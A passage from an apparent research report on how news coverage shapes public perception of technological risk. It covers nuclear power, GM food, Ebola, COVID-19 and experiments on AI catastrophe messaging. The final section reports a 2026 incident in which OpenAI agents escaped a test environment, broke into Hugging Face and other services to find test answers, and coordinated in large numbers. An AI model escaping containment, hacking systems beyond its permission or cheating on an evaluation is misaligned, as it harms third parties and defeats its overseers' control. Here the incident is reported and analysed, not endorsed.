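Rothman and Lichter (1987) gave a more political explanation in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*. They argued that some elite groups' worry about new technology was partly a substitute for criticism of American society. They also argued that journalists' ideology influenced their coverage of nuclear energy, and that this coverage helped mislead the public about what scientists believed.

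The two political scientists summarized their evidence in *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, published in The Christian Science Monitor shortly after Chernobyl. They had polled 1,000 leading scientists and engineers, who judged American nuclear plants safe by about six to one. Two out of three said they would live near a reactor. But among the experts cited in coverage of nuclear safety from 1970 to 1983, critics of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in newsmagazines and five to one on television.

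This is good evidence that the news misrepresented expert opinion, but much weaker evidence that ideology was the reason. On a scale of attitudes to nuclear power from −9 to +9, scientists averaged 3.34 and general reporters at major national newspapers averaged 1.16, so the reporters were less enthusiastic but still slightly in favor. Rothman and Lichter also found that antinuclear scientists were much more willing than others to go public and more likely to write popular articles. Reporters on deadline quote the people who are willing to talk, which could have skewed the coverage whatever the reporters' own views.

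Reporters also had reasons for distrust. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the accident probabilities in the summary of its main safety study. Two months later, the owner of the Three Mile Island plant withheld information from officials and the press during the first two days of the accident there. Reports that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode were wrong, but they accurately conveyed the view of the commission's Washington office. The official inquiry found more reassuring than alarming statements in both newspaper and television coverage of the accident.

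Some stories did exaggerate badly. In 1982 someone leaked to the press a draft study by Sandia National Laboratories, which estimated that the worst accident at a New Jersey nuclear site could cause 102,000 early deaths. The chance of consequences that severe before 2000 was 0.0002%. Some accounts gave readers the impression that it was 2%, the figure for a broader class of severe accidents, and so overstated the danger ten-thousandfold. The industry bought full-page advertisements to correct them. Critics replied that the draft itself had left out the worst-case figures.

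Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports that one person in four in a national poll accused the press of "greatly exaggerating" the danger. In a poll of the Rocky Mountain states, 40% called the coverage "basically opinionated and emotional" and 38% "basically factual and objective". Opposition to nuclear power still rose, which suggests either that the skeptics were not the people who changed their minds or that distrusting the press does little to stop its coverage from changing people's minds.

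Like nuclear power, AI is associated with weapons, its experts disagree in public, and its industry gives people reasons to be suspicious. But Rothman and Lichter needed agreement among most nuclear experts to show that the news misrepresented their views, and AI researchers lack that agreement.

The nuclear and AI industries also talk about risk very differently. Nuclear companies paid to reassure people. In 1983 their Committee for Energy Awareness planned to spend about $27 million, while critics spent about $4 million a year. Warnings from inside the industry were rare enough to be notable, as when three engineers left General Electric in 1976 to show their concern about safety. The heads of leading AI companies, however, have themselves signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. People may find such warnings more credible because they come from the makers, or less credible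 because the makers keep building the technology.

AI also differs from nuclear power in daily use. People who use AI know that they do, but hardly anyone notices using nuclear power, because electricity from a reactor is no different from electricity from coal. The closest nuclear equivalent is living near a plant. Most people near the Trojan plant in Oregon still approved of it after Three Mile Island, mainly because it produced power they needed, while the utility's customers in general were ambivalent. Near some other plants, though, local support turned into majority opposition. Experiencing a technology's benefits may help protect its reputation, but an accident elsewhere can still damage it.

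### Modified food in Britain and America

In the spring of 1999 British newspapers greatly increased their reporting on the risks of genetically modified food, which some called "Frankenfood". *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) uses data on British attitudes from before, during and after the surge. Such data are rare because nobody knows in advance when a scare will begin.

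The perceived risk of modified food rose as reporting increased and fell again afterwards, as expected under the social amplification framework. Belief in its benefits fell and did not recover, and Frewer and colleagues described the drop as apparently permanent. Trust in the institutions that regulate food did not change.

The loss of perceived benefit may have mattered more than the temporary fear. Someone who no longer thinks a modified tomato is dangerous still won't buy it if they see no benefit in it. A poll about danger alone would have suggested that the scare was over.

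"Permanently" can only refer to the period the researchers measured. The uproar was also national, so there was no comparable group of people who had missed the news. Still, the rise and fall of perceived risk is hard to explain without the coverage, since modified food was no more dangerous in April than in January.

The scare also came when British newspapers were publishing many more reports on risk. In *Changes to the amplification of risk information within the British press*, Rooke (2020) analysed 63,423 newspaper reports on risk from 1985 to 2017. The yearly number rose from 803 in 1995 to 3,187 in 2000. Journalists told Rooke that the turning point was the government's admission that mad cow disease could pass to humans, which vindicated newspapers that had doubted years of official assurances. Reporters then distrusted assurances about other technologies, and campaign groups gave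 them equally confident predictions of hidden harm. If trust in regulators had already fallen, that might be why Frewer and colleagues saw no further drop in 1999.

Rooke found that from about 2005 reporters turned from campaigners to academics as sources, and the academics' tentative language made the stories less certain. Rooke considers this a decline in amplification. By Mazur's reasoning, a story full of scientists expressing doubts should worry readers more. Rooke studied newspapers and journalists, not readers, so the thesis can't be used to determine which view is right.

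British researchers also disagreed about how much the amplification framework explains. Frewer and colleagues considered it a useful start, especially when the news presents an event as a new hazard in a crisis. A year earlier, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE 2001) had concluded that the framework raises good research questions but doesn't adequately explain how people use many competing media. The report described the public as sophisticated users of the news.

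The United States had no comparable uproar in 1999, and American farmers kept planting modified crops. Even so, in surveys from 2014 reported in Canadian Underwriter's *Nuclear power gets more support offshore drilling less from scientists* (2015), 57% of the American public said modified food was unsafe and 37% said it was safe. Among members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 88% called it safe.

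Most Americans thought a common food was unsafe but did not make it a major political issue.

How the news frames a particular use of a technology may affect public concern more than how it frames the technology itself. Marks and colleagues (2007), in *Mass media framing of biotechnology*, describe evidence that reporters were ambivalent about biotechnology in farming and more positive about it in medicine, and that public attitudes seemed to show the same difference. This may be because both reporters and the public value medical cures more than cheaper food. AI has even more varied uses, and someone could welcome it in cancer screening and fear it in weapons whether or not the news influenced them.

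The feared harms of modified food, like those of catastrophic AI risk, were mostly hypothetical. But the first modified crops mainly benefited farmers, so British shoppers had little experience of any advantage to weigh against the headlines, whereas many people know from their own work what AI can do for them. The longest-lasting effect of alarming news in Britain was a loss of belief in modified food's benefits, and such news should therefore be less likely to destroy belief in AI's benefits. Shoppers could also protect themselves by choosing different food, but a person can't escape an AI catastrophe by not using AI.

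### Ebola on American television

During an epidemic, researchers can compare the amount of news coverage with the number of cases. By the end of October 2014, Ebola was killing thousands in West Africa, but laboratories had confirmed only four cases in the United States, one of them fatal. The major American networks showed about 1,000 segments on Ebola between October 3 and November 5, according to a report cited in *Perceptions and plans for prevention of Ebola*. *Vaccination hesitancy* cites polls in which 68% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about a large outbreak in the United States within a year.

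In *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear* (2015), Towers, Afzal and colleagues examined how much of the public interest in Ebola came from the news. They collected six weeks of daily figures on tweets and on Google searches for "Ebola", "Ebola symptoms" and "Do I have Ebola". Almost none of the people searching in America can have had the disease. The team measured coverage by the number of Ebola videos that Fox News and MSNBC posted each day.

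They then adapted a model of infectious disease, with news videos in the role of the germ. In its simplest form,

$$\text{searches per day} = \beta \times V \times \frac{S}{N}$$

where *V* is the number of videos that day, *S* is the number of people whom a video could still prompt to search, *N* is the population, and *β* is how strongly each video would act if everyone were susceptible. People who search leave the susceptible group, so *S* shrinks. At the start, one video prompted about 22,000 searches for "Ebola", and ten would have prompted about 220,000. Once half of the susceptible people had searched and lost interest, the same ten videos would prompt only 110,000.

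The model accounted for 65% to 76% of the day-to-day variation in the searches and tweets. When Towers and colleagues fitted it to the first three weeks, it predicted the later weeks better than a simple formula that ignored boredom. They found no significant evidence that conversation added to the effect of the videos, or that anyone who lost interest regained it during the six weeks.

They also reversed the model to test whether public interest was driving the news. The reversed model did much worse. For tweets that mentioned Ebola, it accounted for 38% of the variation, compared with 75% in the original direction. This makes it unlikely that the networks were merely following their audiences, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. For example, a nurse's diagnosis can prompt both television reports and online searches on the same day. A separate test of whether one day's videos helped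 predict the next day's tweets did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Towers and colleagues measured what they call interest or panic, and their figures suggest that it was mostly interest. Americans searched Google for "Ebola" about 26 million times, but for "Do I have Ebola" only about 22,000 times. The content of the coverage may have contributed to the wider concern in the polls. *Media Messages and Perception of Risk for Ebola Virus Infection, United States* (Sell, Boddie and colleagues, 2017) found that American news stories frequently included messages likely to raise perceived risk, but the study didn't measure the messages' effect on readers.

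The finding about boredom probably applies to AI. In the newsroom experiments by King and colleagues, coverage of subjects far less frightening than Ebola also produced a surge of posts that faded within a week. A dramatic AI story should therefore bring a rush of attention that fades unless later stories contain something new.

Fear of Ebola also had a natural end point, when officials could announce that the last American patient had recovered. Nobody can make a similar announcement about AI, because the feared event hasn't begun and the systems keep becoming more capable. Some warnings about AI also come from companies that sell it, whereas the health agencies that warned about Ebola had nothing to sell.

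### Bad news about COVID-19

News about COVID-19 stayed negative even when new cases fell. Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook (2020), in *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?*, measured the tone of English-language coverage and rated 91% of stories in major American outlets as negative, compared with 54% in major outlets elsewhere and 65% in scientific journals. American stories about rising cases outnumbered stories about falling cases by 5.5 to one, even when cases were falling. Good news about vaccine trials and reopening schools didn't change the pattern.

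The negativity did not depend on the politics of an outlet's audience, so an explanation like Rothman and Lichter's, that reporters' ideology slants the news, fits poorly. Sacerdote and colleagues found that readers of the major American outlets strongly preferred negative stories, which is better evidence of an appetite for bad news than the few popular AI articles that critics usually cite.

Negative stories can be accurate even when infections are falling, because the number may still be very large. The St. Louis Fed's *Perspectives on U.S. Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* plots the tone of the news beside the weekly average of new American cases, so it is easy to see that the two didn't move together. The comparison doesn't establish how negative coverage should have been at a given level of infection. The difference in tone between American and foreign outlets is harder to justify,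 because the pandemic was bad news everywhere.

The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman wrote in *Media Coverage of Risk Controversies* (1994) that alarming content is generally more common than reassuring content, but that the wish to prevent panic seems to moderate coverage in an emergency. Reassuring statements predominated at Three Mile Island, which fits this account. American coverage of the pandemic doesn't fit it, perhaps because the restraint lasts days and not months.

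Sacerdote and colleagues measured the news and what people chose to read, but not how afraid it made them. A comparison like theirs between stories and case numbers would be valuable for AI, but there is no agreed figure for how close the world is to an AI catastrophe. Without one, a run of frightening stories might reflect growing danger or the same reluctance to report improvement.

### How long concern lasts

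The initial reactions in these cases faded quickly. Opposition to nuclear power subsided within two months of Three Mile Island, British fear of modified food fell back after the headlines stopped, and people who had looked up Ebola didn't look it up again. But opposition to nuclear power settled at a higher level than before the accident. Majority support for building more plants disappeared, and by 1983 slightly over half of Americans considered existing reactors dangerous.

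Coverage may have contributed to that lasting change. In *Nuclear Power*, Cohen and Lichter gave activists and the mass media much of the blame for the end of new reactor orders after 1979. But growth in electricity demand had also slowed and construction costs had soared, which would have discouraged utilities even with more favorable coverage.

Reactions to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan varied by country. In Switzerland, according to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, reporters were covering the benefits of nuclear power about as often as before the accident in less than a year, while attention to its drawbacks stayed high. France, which depends on nuclear power more than any other country, saw no sustained increase in opposition. People may be reluctant to turn against a technology they depend on, which could become true of AI.

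In the United States, opinion has since shifted in favor of nuclear energy. The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found 77% in favor, matching the record high. Ainsworth (2026) describes a shift from talking about nuclear energy as a catastrophic risk to talking about its benefits for cutting carbon emissions. But only 35% of the survey's respondents felt strongly either way. That fits the argument in *Nuclear Cognition* (2022) that most people think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks, and that their answers mostly reflect their political and cultural identities. If so, researchers who compared headlines with polls may have been studying weakly held opinions.

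Even weakly held opinions can have lasting consequences once legislators act on them. By 1983, laws and regulations in ten American states prevented utilities from getting a license for a new reactor until they met certain conditions, such as showing that the waste could be disposed of. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) still ranks public opposition among the main obstacles to new plants.

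Wisconsin ended its restrictions on nuclear power in 2016, and the news media largely missed it. Reporters look for conflict, and they found hardly any here. *No conflict, no coverage* (2018) draws on interviews with public relations people in politics and the nuclear industry, who had made a concerted effort to control how the repeal was framed. The study didn't measure public opinion, so it can't show that coverage would have alarmed anyone. But an AI company could drop a safety commitment in the same way, by making sure that nobody with a public platform objected.

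## What experiments show about news of AI catastrophe

Experiments can show whether a news story changes how people perceive the risk of AI. Researchers choose at random which participants read an alarming story about AI, so a difference between them and the other participants that is too large to be luck must come from the story. Researchers couldn't make this comparison for news coverage of Ebola in October 2014, because they couldn't rerun the month without television to see whether Americans would still have searched for the disease.

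These experiments show that alarming texts raise perceived risk in people who have just read them, usually by a modest amount. They provide much less evidence about what happens a month later, or when people can ignore the text.

### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest of these tests in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They surveyed 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

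Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short lead texts. The first group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity, the second's covered present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's covered benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

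Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who saw the catastrophe headlines and the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, enough that a few will seem true by chance, so they corrected for this. An asterisk marks the effects that remained statistically significant after the correction.

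| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
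| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading five alarming headlines in a row made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the effect was small. The average answer rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as it would if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one step and the rest stayed where they were.

It is also hard to say exactly which belief changed. For the capability question, participants judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone can think AI capable of ending humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi added the separate questions about likelihood and impact because of this ambiguity.

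Whichever headlines they had seen, participants considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely. But they rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which taken literally would mean that human extinction is roughly as serious as lost jobs or biased software. Few people can believe that, so the ratings probably reflect a general feeling about each subject more than a considered estimate.

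### What is left of the distraction argument

If reading about extinction distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only result in the table that clearly suggests this is a 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of present harms in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger June experiment found no such drop, and its results make a true decrease of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

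In February, the headlines about AI catastrophe even raised people's belief that AI can cause present harms. This fits the rival hypothesis that worry about one danger spreads to related ones, although the effect was weaker in June.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants rated each danger separately and never had to choose between them.

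The experiment also differs from a newspaper because its control group read nothing, so the catastrophe headlines did not replace other news. On a front page, a story about extinction takes the place of another story. To test this effect, researchers would need to compare people who read the extinction headlines with people who read the present-harm headlines.

### Longer articles

A full article might affect readers more than a headline. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans and gave some of them a mock news story of about 400 words. One version was about how AI would improve diagnosis, make streets safer and personalize lessons. The other was pessimistic about the same subjects and included, for example, a warning that students might never learn to write. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

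The gloomy article lowered people's ratings of AI's future effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 on a seven-point scale, while the cheerful one raised them by 0.40. The gloomy article also increased support for federal regulation (by 0.21) and reduced trust in science to solve problems (by 0.22), but the cheerful one did neither. This fits Weinberg's remark that scaring people is easier than "unscaring" them, though the difference may be because the gloomy article was better written. However, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a survey of 2,142 Americans, found that positive messages about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulation.

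The gloomy article's effects are large for a survey experiment, but it was mostly about everyday harms, so they are weak evidence of how people react to news of catastrophe. Bingaman and colleagues mentioned catastrophe in an earlier experiment, in a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read that sentence, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no message.

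The mock-article experiment also had a flaw. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This removed impatient people from the article groups but not from the control group, so the groups were no longer quite alike.

A master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles explaining that advanced AI could cause a disaster through misuse or loss of control. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope.

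The frightening article raised perceived existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. However, readers found it less credible than the other articles, which limited its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, by amounts that did not differ significantly. The author calls the work "highly imperfect", and it tested only one article for each tone. Still, the result suggests that journalists can persuade readers that AI should be regulated without frightening them.

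### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Critics of AI news often object to language that makes software sound like a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans packets of excerpts from published articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets used human-like wording, such as "how they think", and the other half made the same points in plainer language, such as "the mechanisms behind them". After excluding people who failed a reading test, they had 815 participants.

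The wording made almost no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control to AI, and was inconclusive on the other. This experiment gives little reason to think that verbs frighten people, though Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to watch the verbs may still help with accuracy. But the packets were neutral explanations, so the result may not apply to headlines about a "rogue" model that "resorted to blackmail".

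Ninety-seven participants read a different packet, which Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. They also lost confidence in safety testing, where the same ratio was about 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is surprising because that worry is much closer to catastrophic AI risk than the other two measures are.

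The question about society gives the most reliable result of the three. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, and gave everyone the same set first. If people tended to answer the later questions about testing more gloomily, confidence would seem to fall whatever they had read. Comparing the Doomsday readers with readers of the neutral packets would have exposed this, but Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with their earlier ones.

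### Why before-and-after surveys exaggerate

The earliest research on AI warnings had the same weakness. In December 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, campaigners concerned about human extinction began showing people real articles and videos on the subject and asking their views before and after. Among 500 Americans and Dutch people, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

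The campaigners' organization, Existential Risk Observatory, repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items from CNN, CNBC, the *Economist*, *Time* and Fox News. Average concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Estimates of the chance of extinction rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, most after Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, which called for shutting down AI development.

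Neither round had a control group, so every change between the first answer and the second counted as an effect of the article. Some of the change probably had other causes. Being asked about extinction makes people think about it, and they may revise their answer after a few minutes' thought, whatever they read in between. People who answer a question, read an article about AI killing everyone and then see the same question again can also easily guess that the researchers hope the answer will go up.

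Suppose that people who read an article about AI catastrophe raise their estimate of the risk from 14% to 20%, while a control group that reads about gardening goes from 14% to 18%. Without the control group, researchers would attribute a rise of six percentage points to the article, when it caused a rise of two.

One of the Observatory's measures was especially prone to this error. Before and after reading an article about AI causing human extinction, participants listed three events that might cause it. In most of the seven groups, about half ranked AI higher the second time or mentioned it for the first time. That may show only that they remembered the article.

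The answers people gave before reading anything are more informative. The share who listed AI unprompted rose from 6.9% in the first round to 12.3% in the second. The Observatory suggests that coverage of ChatGPT caused the increase. That is plausible, but at least 80% of the second group knew of ChatGPT, and many may have formed a view by using it.

For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed about 500 Americans on how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or something close to it. Each person then read one of 11 short arguments and answered again. One argument was a decoy that served as a control. The survey introduced it as a reason that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music.

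After reading an argument, 20% of people raised their estimate of the risk, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3% on average. The decoy argument was among the three least effective at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. Some participants' answers made little sense. For example, one gave an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate of the risk from 26% to zero.

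AI Impacts calls its poll "small and scrappy". People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, than those who didn't, perhaps because they couldn't find the same spot twice. Even so, the decoy is a useful warning about every before-and-after survey of this kind, since some people will call a supposed argument for doom compelling even when it doesn't argue for doom.

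A survey at Harvard has the same problem in a more extreme form. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, mainly because people chose among wide ranges, so a few people switching ranges could move it by 20 points.

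These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, the speaker co-wrote the study, and about half the audience didn't complete both surveys. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure. Their most useful finding is that estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. If news readers respond similarly, each additional warning will change fewer minds as the arguments become familiar.

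### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

People can accept a warning about AI without taking the action campaigners want. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction is a poor subject for mobilizing the public. They say this is because people avoid the subject of death, see no connection between extinction and their own lives, and tend to underestimate exponential growth.

In October 2025, 1,063 Americans were surveyed about 18 short messages on AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction ranked last.

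The method is good at ranking messages because people have to choose between them, but for the same reason it can't show that any message fails. Even if all 18 messages had strongly motivated people to act, one would still have ranked last. A control group that saw no message could have shown whether the extinction messages made people more or less willing to act.

The paper's abstract calls extinction the worst theme "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked fourth of six. Three sentences are a small sample of what someone could say about extinction, and one badly received message can lower a whole theme's score, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. Weapons of mass destruction, another of the six themes, did moderately well. A weapon made with AI's help could kill millions, so the test is stronger evidence against messages about extinction than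 against messages about catastrophe in general.

Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low through years of prominent warnings, while searches for "AI suicide" surged after news of teenagers' deaths. People searching for a named tragedy may just want the details, and the researchers concede that searches don't reliably predict mobilization and that nobody has directly tested their three psychological explanations on AI. They also list the nuclear war film *The Day After* among those that mobilized the public, which fits these explanations poorly. They attribute the exception to people in 1983 still remembering the Second World War.

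A later British trial with a stronger design reached a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Extinction was the least mobilizing harm, scoring 14 out of 100. The post adds that PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest yet, in London in February.

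Extinction ranked last in two studies that used different methods in different countries, so it is fairly likely to motivate people less than jobs or children do. But both studies rely on what people say they would do. The lab's funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, also proposed measuring actions such as signing a petition, which would be better evidence.

This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, because headlines about extinction can make people think AI is more dangerous without making them willing to write to a senator.

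### Messengers, victims and incidents

The two Fox News items raised concern the least, and fewer participants trusted Fox, so Existential Risk Observatory suggested that trusted outlets change more minds. Differences in content could also explain the result, since the Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while CNN's featured the computer scientist Stuart Russell arguing for a pause. To measure the effect of the outlet alone, researchers would have to show everyone the same story under different logos.

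Citing experts can backfire. Of the arguments that AI Impacts tested, the appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. Participants read that experts give human extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". A reader of the results convincingly explained the outcome by noting that many participants had started with a higher number. Half of all initial estimates were 11% or more, and someone who has just said 20% may find 5% reassuring. News stories that quote experts' odds could have the same effect on readers who are already worried.

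Stories about particular people seem to raise concern about AI more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harms from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This supports Kasperson and colleagues' claim that dramatization amplifies perceived risk. It might also help explain why messages about extinction do poorly in tests, since a story about everyone has no particular victim.

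No published experiment appears to have made the comparison that matters most for recent coverage, by randomly assigning people to read either an expert's warning or a report of a real incident. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) used the Hugging Face incident only in messages shown to focus groups. If people take incidents as strong signs of further danger, as risk researchers expect, a sober account of the break-in should raise perceived risk more than a dramatic prediction does. Researchers could test this cheaply with two articles of equal length and a control group.

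### One message, one sitting

Participants in these experiments had to read material that many would have scrolled past in ordinary life. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, and the mock-article researchers excluded people who skimmed, so their results describe attentive readers. When Anand and colleagues let Germans browse a realistic news site, a planted story changed what people knew but hardly changed their attitudes, perhaps partly because those readers could leave whenever they liked. Experiments that require attention probably overstate the effect of publishing one article.

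Experiments in which people read a single news story about AI catastrophe may understate the effect of publishing hundreds. Small effects could add up over months of coverage from many outlets, or people could get bored, and a single reading can't show which happens.

The texts also included no counterarguments, whereas in the news a warning from Bengio often appears beside a dismissal from someone at Meta. AI Impacts found evidence by accident that this matters. In its first small poll, each argument for AI risk came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When the group removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average. Mazur hypothesized the opposite, that hearing both sides makes people more wary of a technology. The first poll had only 40 people, so it is weak evidence against his hypothesis.

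Participants gave nearly all their answers within minutes of reading. In King and colleagues' experiments with real newsrooms, the surge in online discussion had disappeared by the sixth day, and in Britain the perceived risk of genetically modified food fell once the headlines stopped. Effects on opinions about AI may fade just as quickly. Researchers could find out by questioning the same people again a month later.

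Finally, these studies mostly measured belief and worry, not salience. Kestin and Soares came closest when they asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, but agreeing was easy because respondents didn't have to rank any other problem lower. An experiment on salience would have people read about AI catastrophe and then name the country's most important problem in response to an open question that doesn't mention AI.

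## How the Hugging Face incident was reported and received

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The incident allowed a rough comparison between news of a real AI incident and warnings of catastrophe.

The known damage was modest. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some credentials and internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models. Most of the alarm therefore came from the incident's signal value, meaning what it suggested about future risks.

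### Six weeks of disclosures

The public learned about the break-in gradually, as the table shows. The table also includes the dates of focus groups on AI risk held by the research firm Engagious, because their timing affects what can be concluded from them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but did not know whose it was |
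| July 21 | OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible |
| July 28 | OpenAI added that its agents had breached four other services |
| July 28 and 29 | Engagious held its first focus groups |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff described the incident in detail at a security conference |
| August 13 and 20 | Engagious held its second round |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research groups published long reports |

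OpenAI was slow to give details. The headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes the situation in late July. A recording of the August 5 talk then went viral. Many viewers found it more unsettling than they had expected, particularly the account of agents cooperating through message boards with no humans involved.

The August 26 reports made the incident look much larger. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed one or two agents carried out the attack. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

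OpenAI influenced what the outside investigators could report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Higgins points out that METR's report did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security breach extended. Journalists therefore had a 91-page independent report that was mostly about the agents' behavior, and they had to rely largely on OpenAI for an account of its precautions. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly influenced reporting about a fumigant in 1984.

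### "Rogue" and "warning shot"

Many early reports described the incident as an escape. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press wire story, opened by comparing the event to science fiction and called it a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of existential risk. The rest of its headline said some people saw a "warning shot", a phrase from Nate Soares, who wanted the world to stop making the models smarter.

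The same story quoted people who weren't alarmed. Some experts saw the hack as part of the trial and error of improving cybersecurity, and a Cornell computer scientist pointed out that models that can attack systems can also help defend them. People who saw only the headline would have missed these views.

The word "rogue" was common in the coverage, though not every outlet used it. A day earlier, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026) had instead described a "self-directed hack" of a kind that some in the industry had long feared. In early August, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) still reported that a model "went rogue". Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, collected several "rogue" headlines, along with one stating that humanity had lost control of "its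 most awesome creation".

Many experts whom reporters consulted disliked the word "rogue." Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the system had done what its operators asked: "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, a set of comments that the British organization issued to journalists, quotes six experts. Three denied that the AI had gone rogue, at least in the science fiction sense, and a fourth warned of "Terminator-Skynet-style" headlines that obscure the facts.

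Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was wrong if it meant the model had developed malicious goals, but right if it meant its behavior had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended. He also disagreed that the system simply did as it was told, because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

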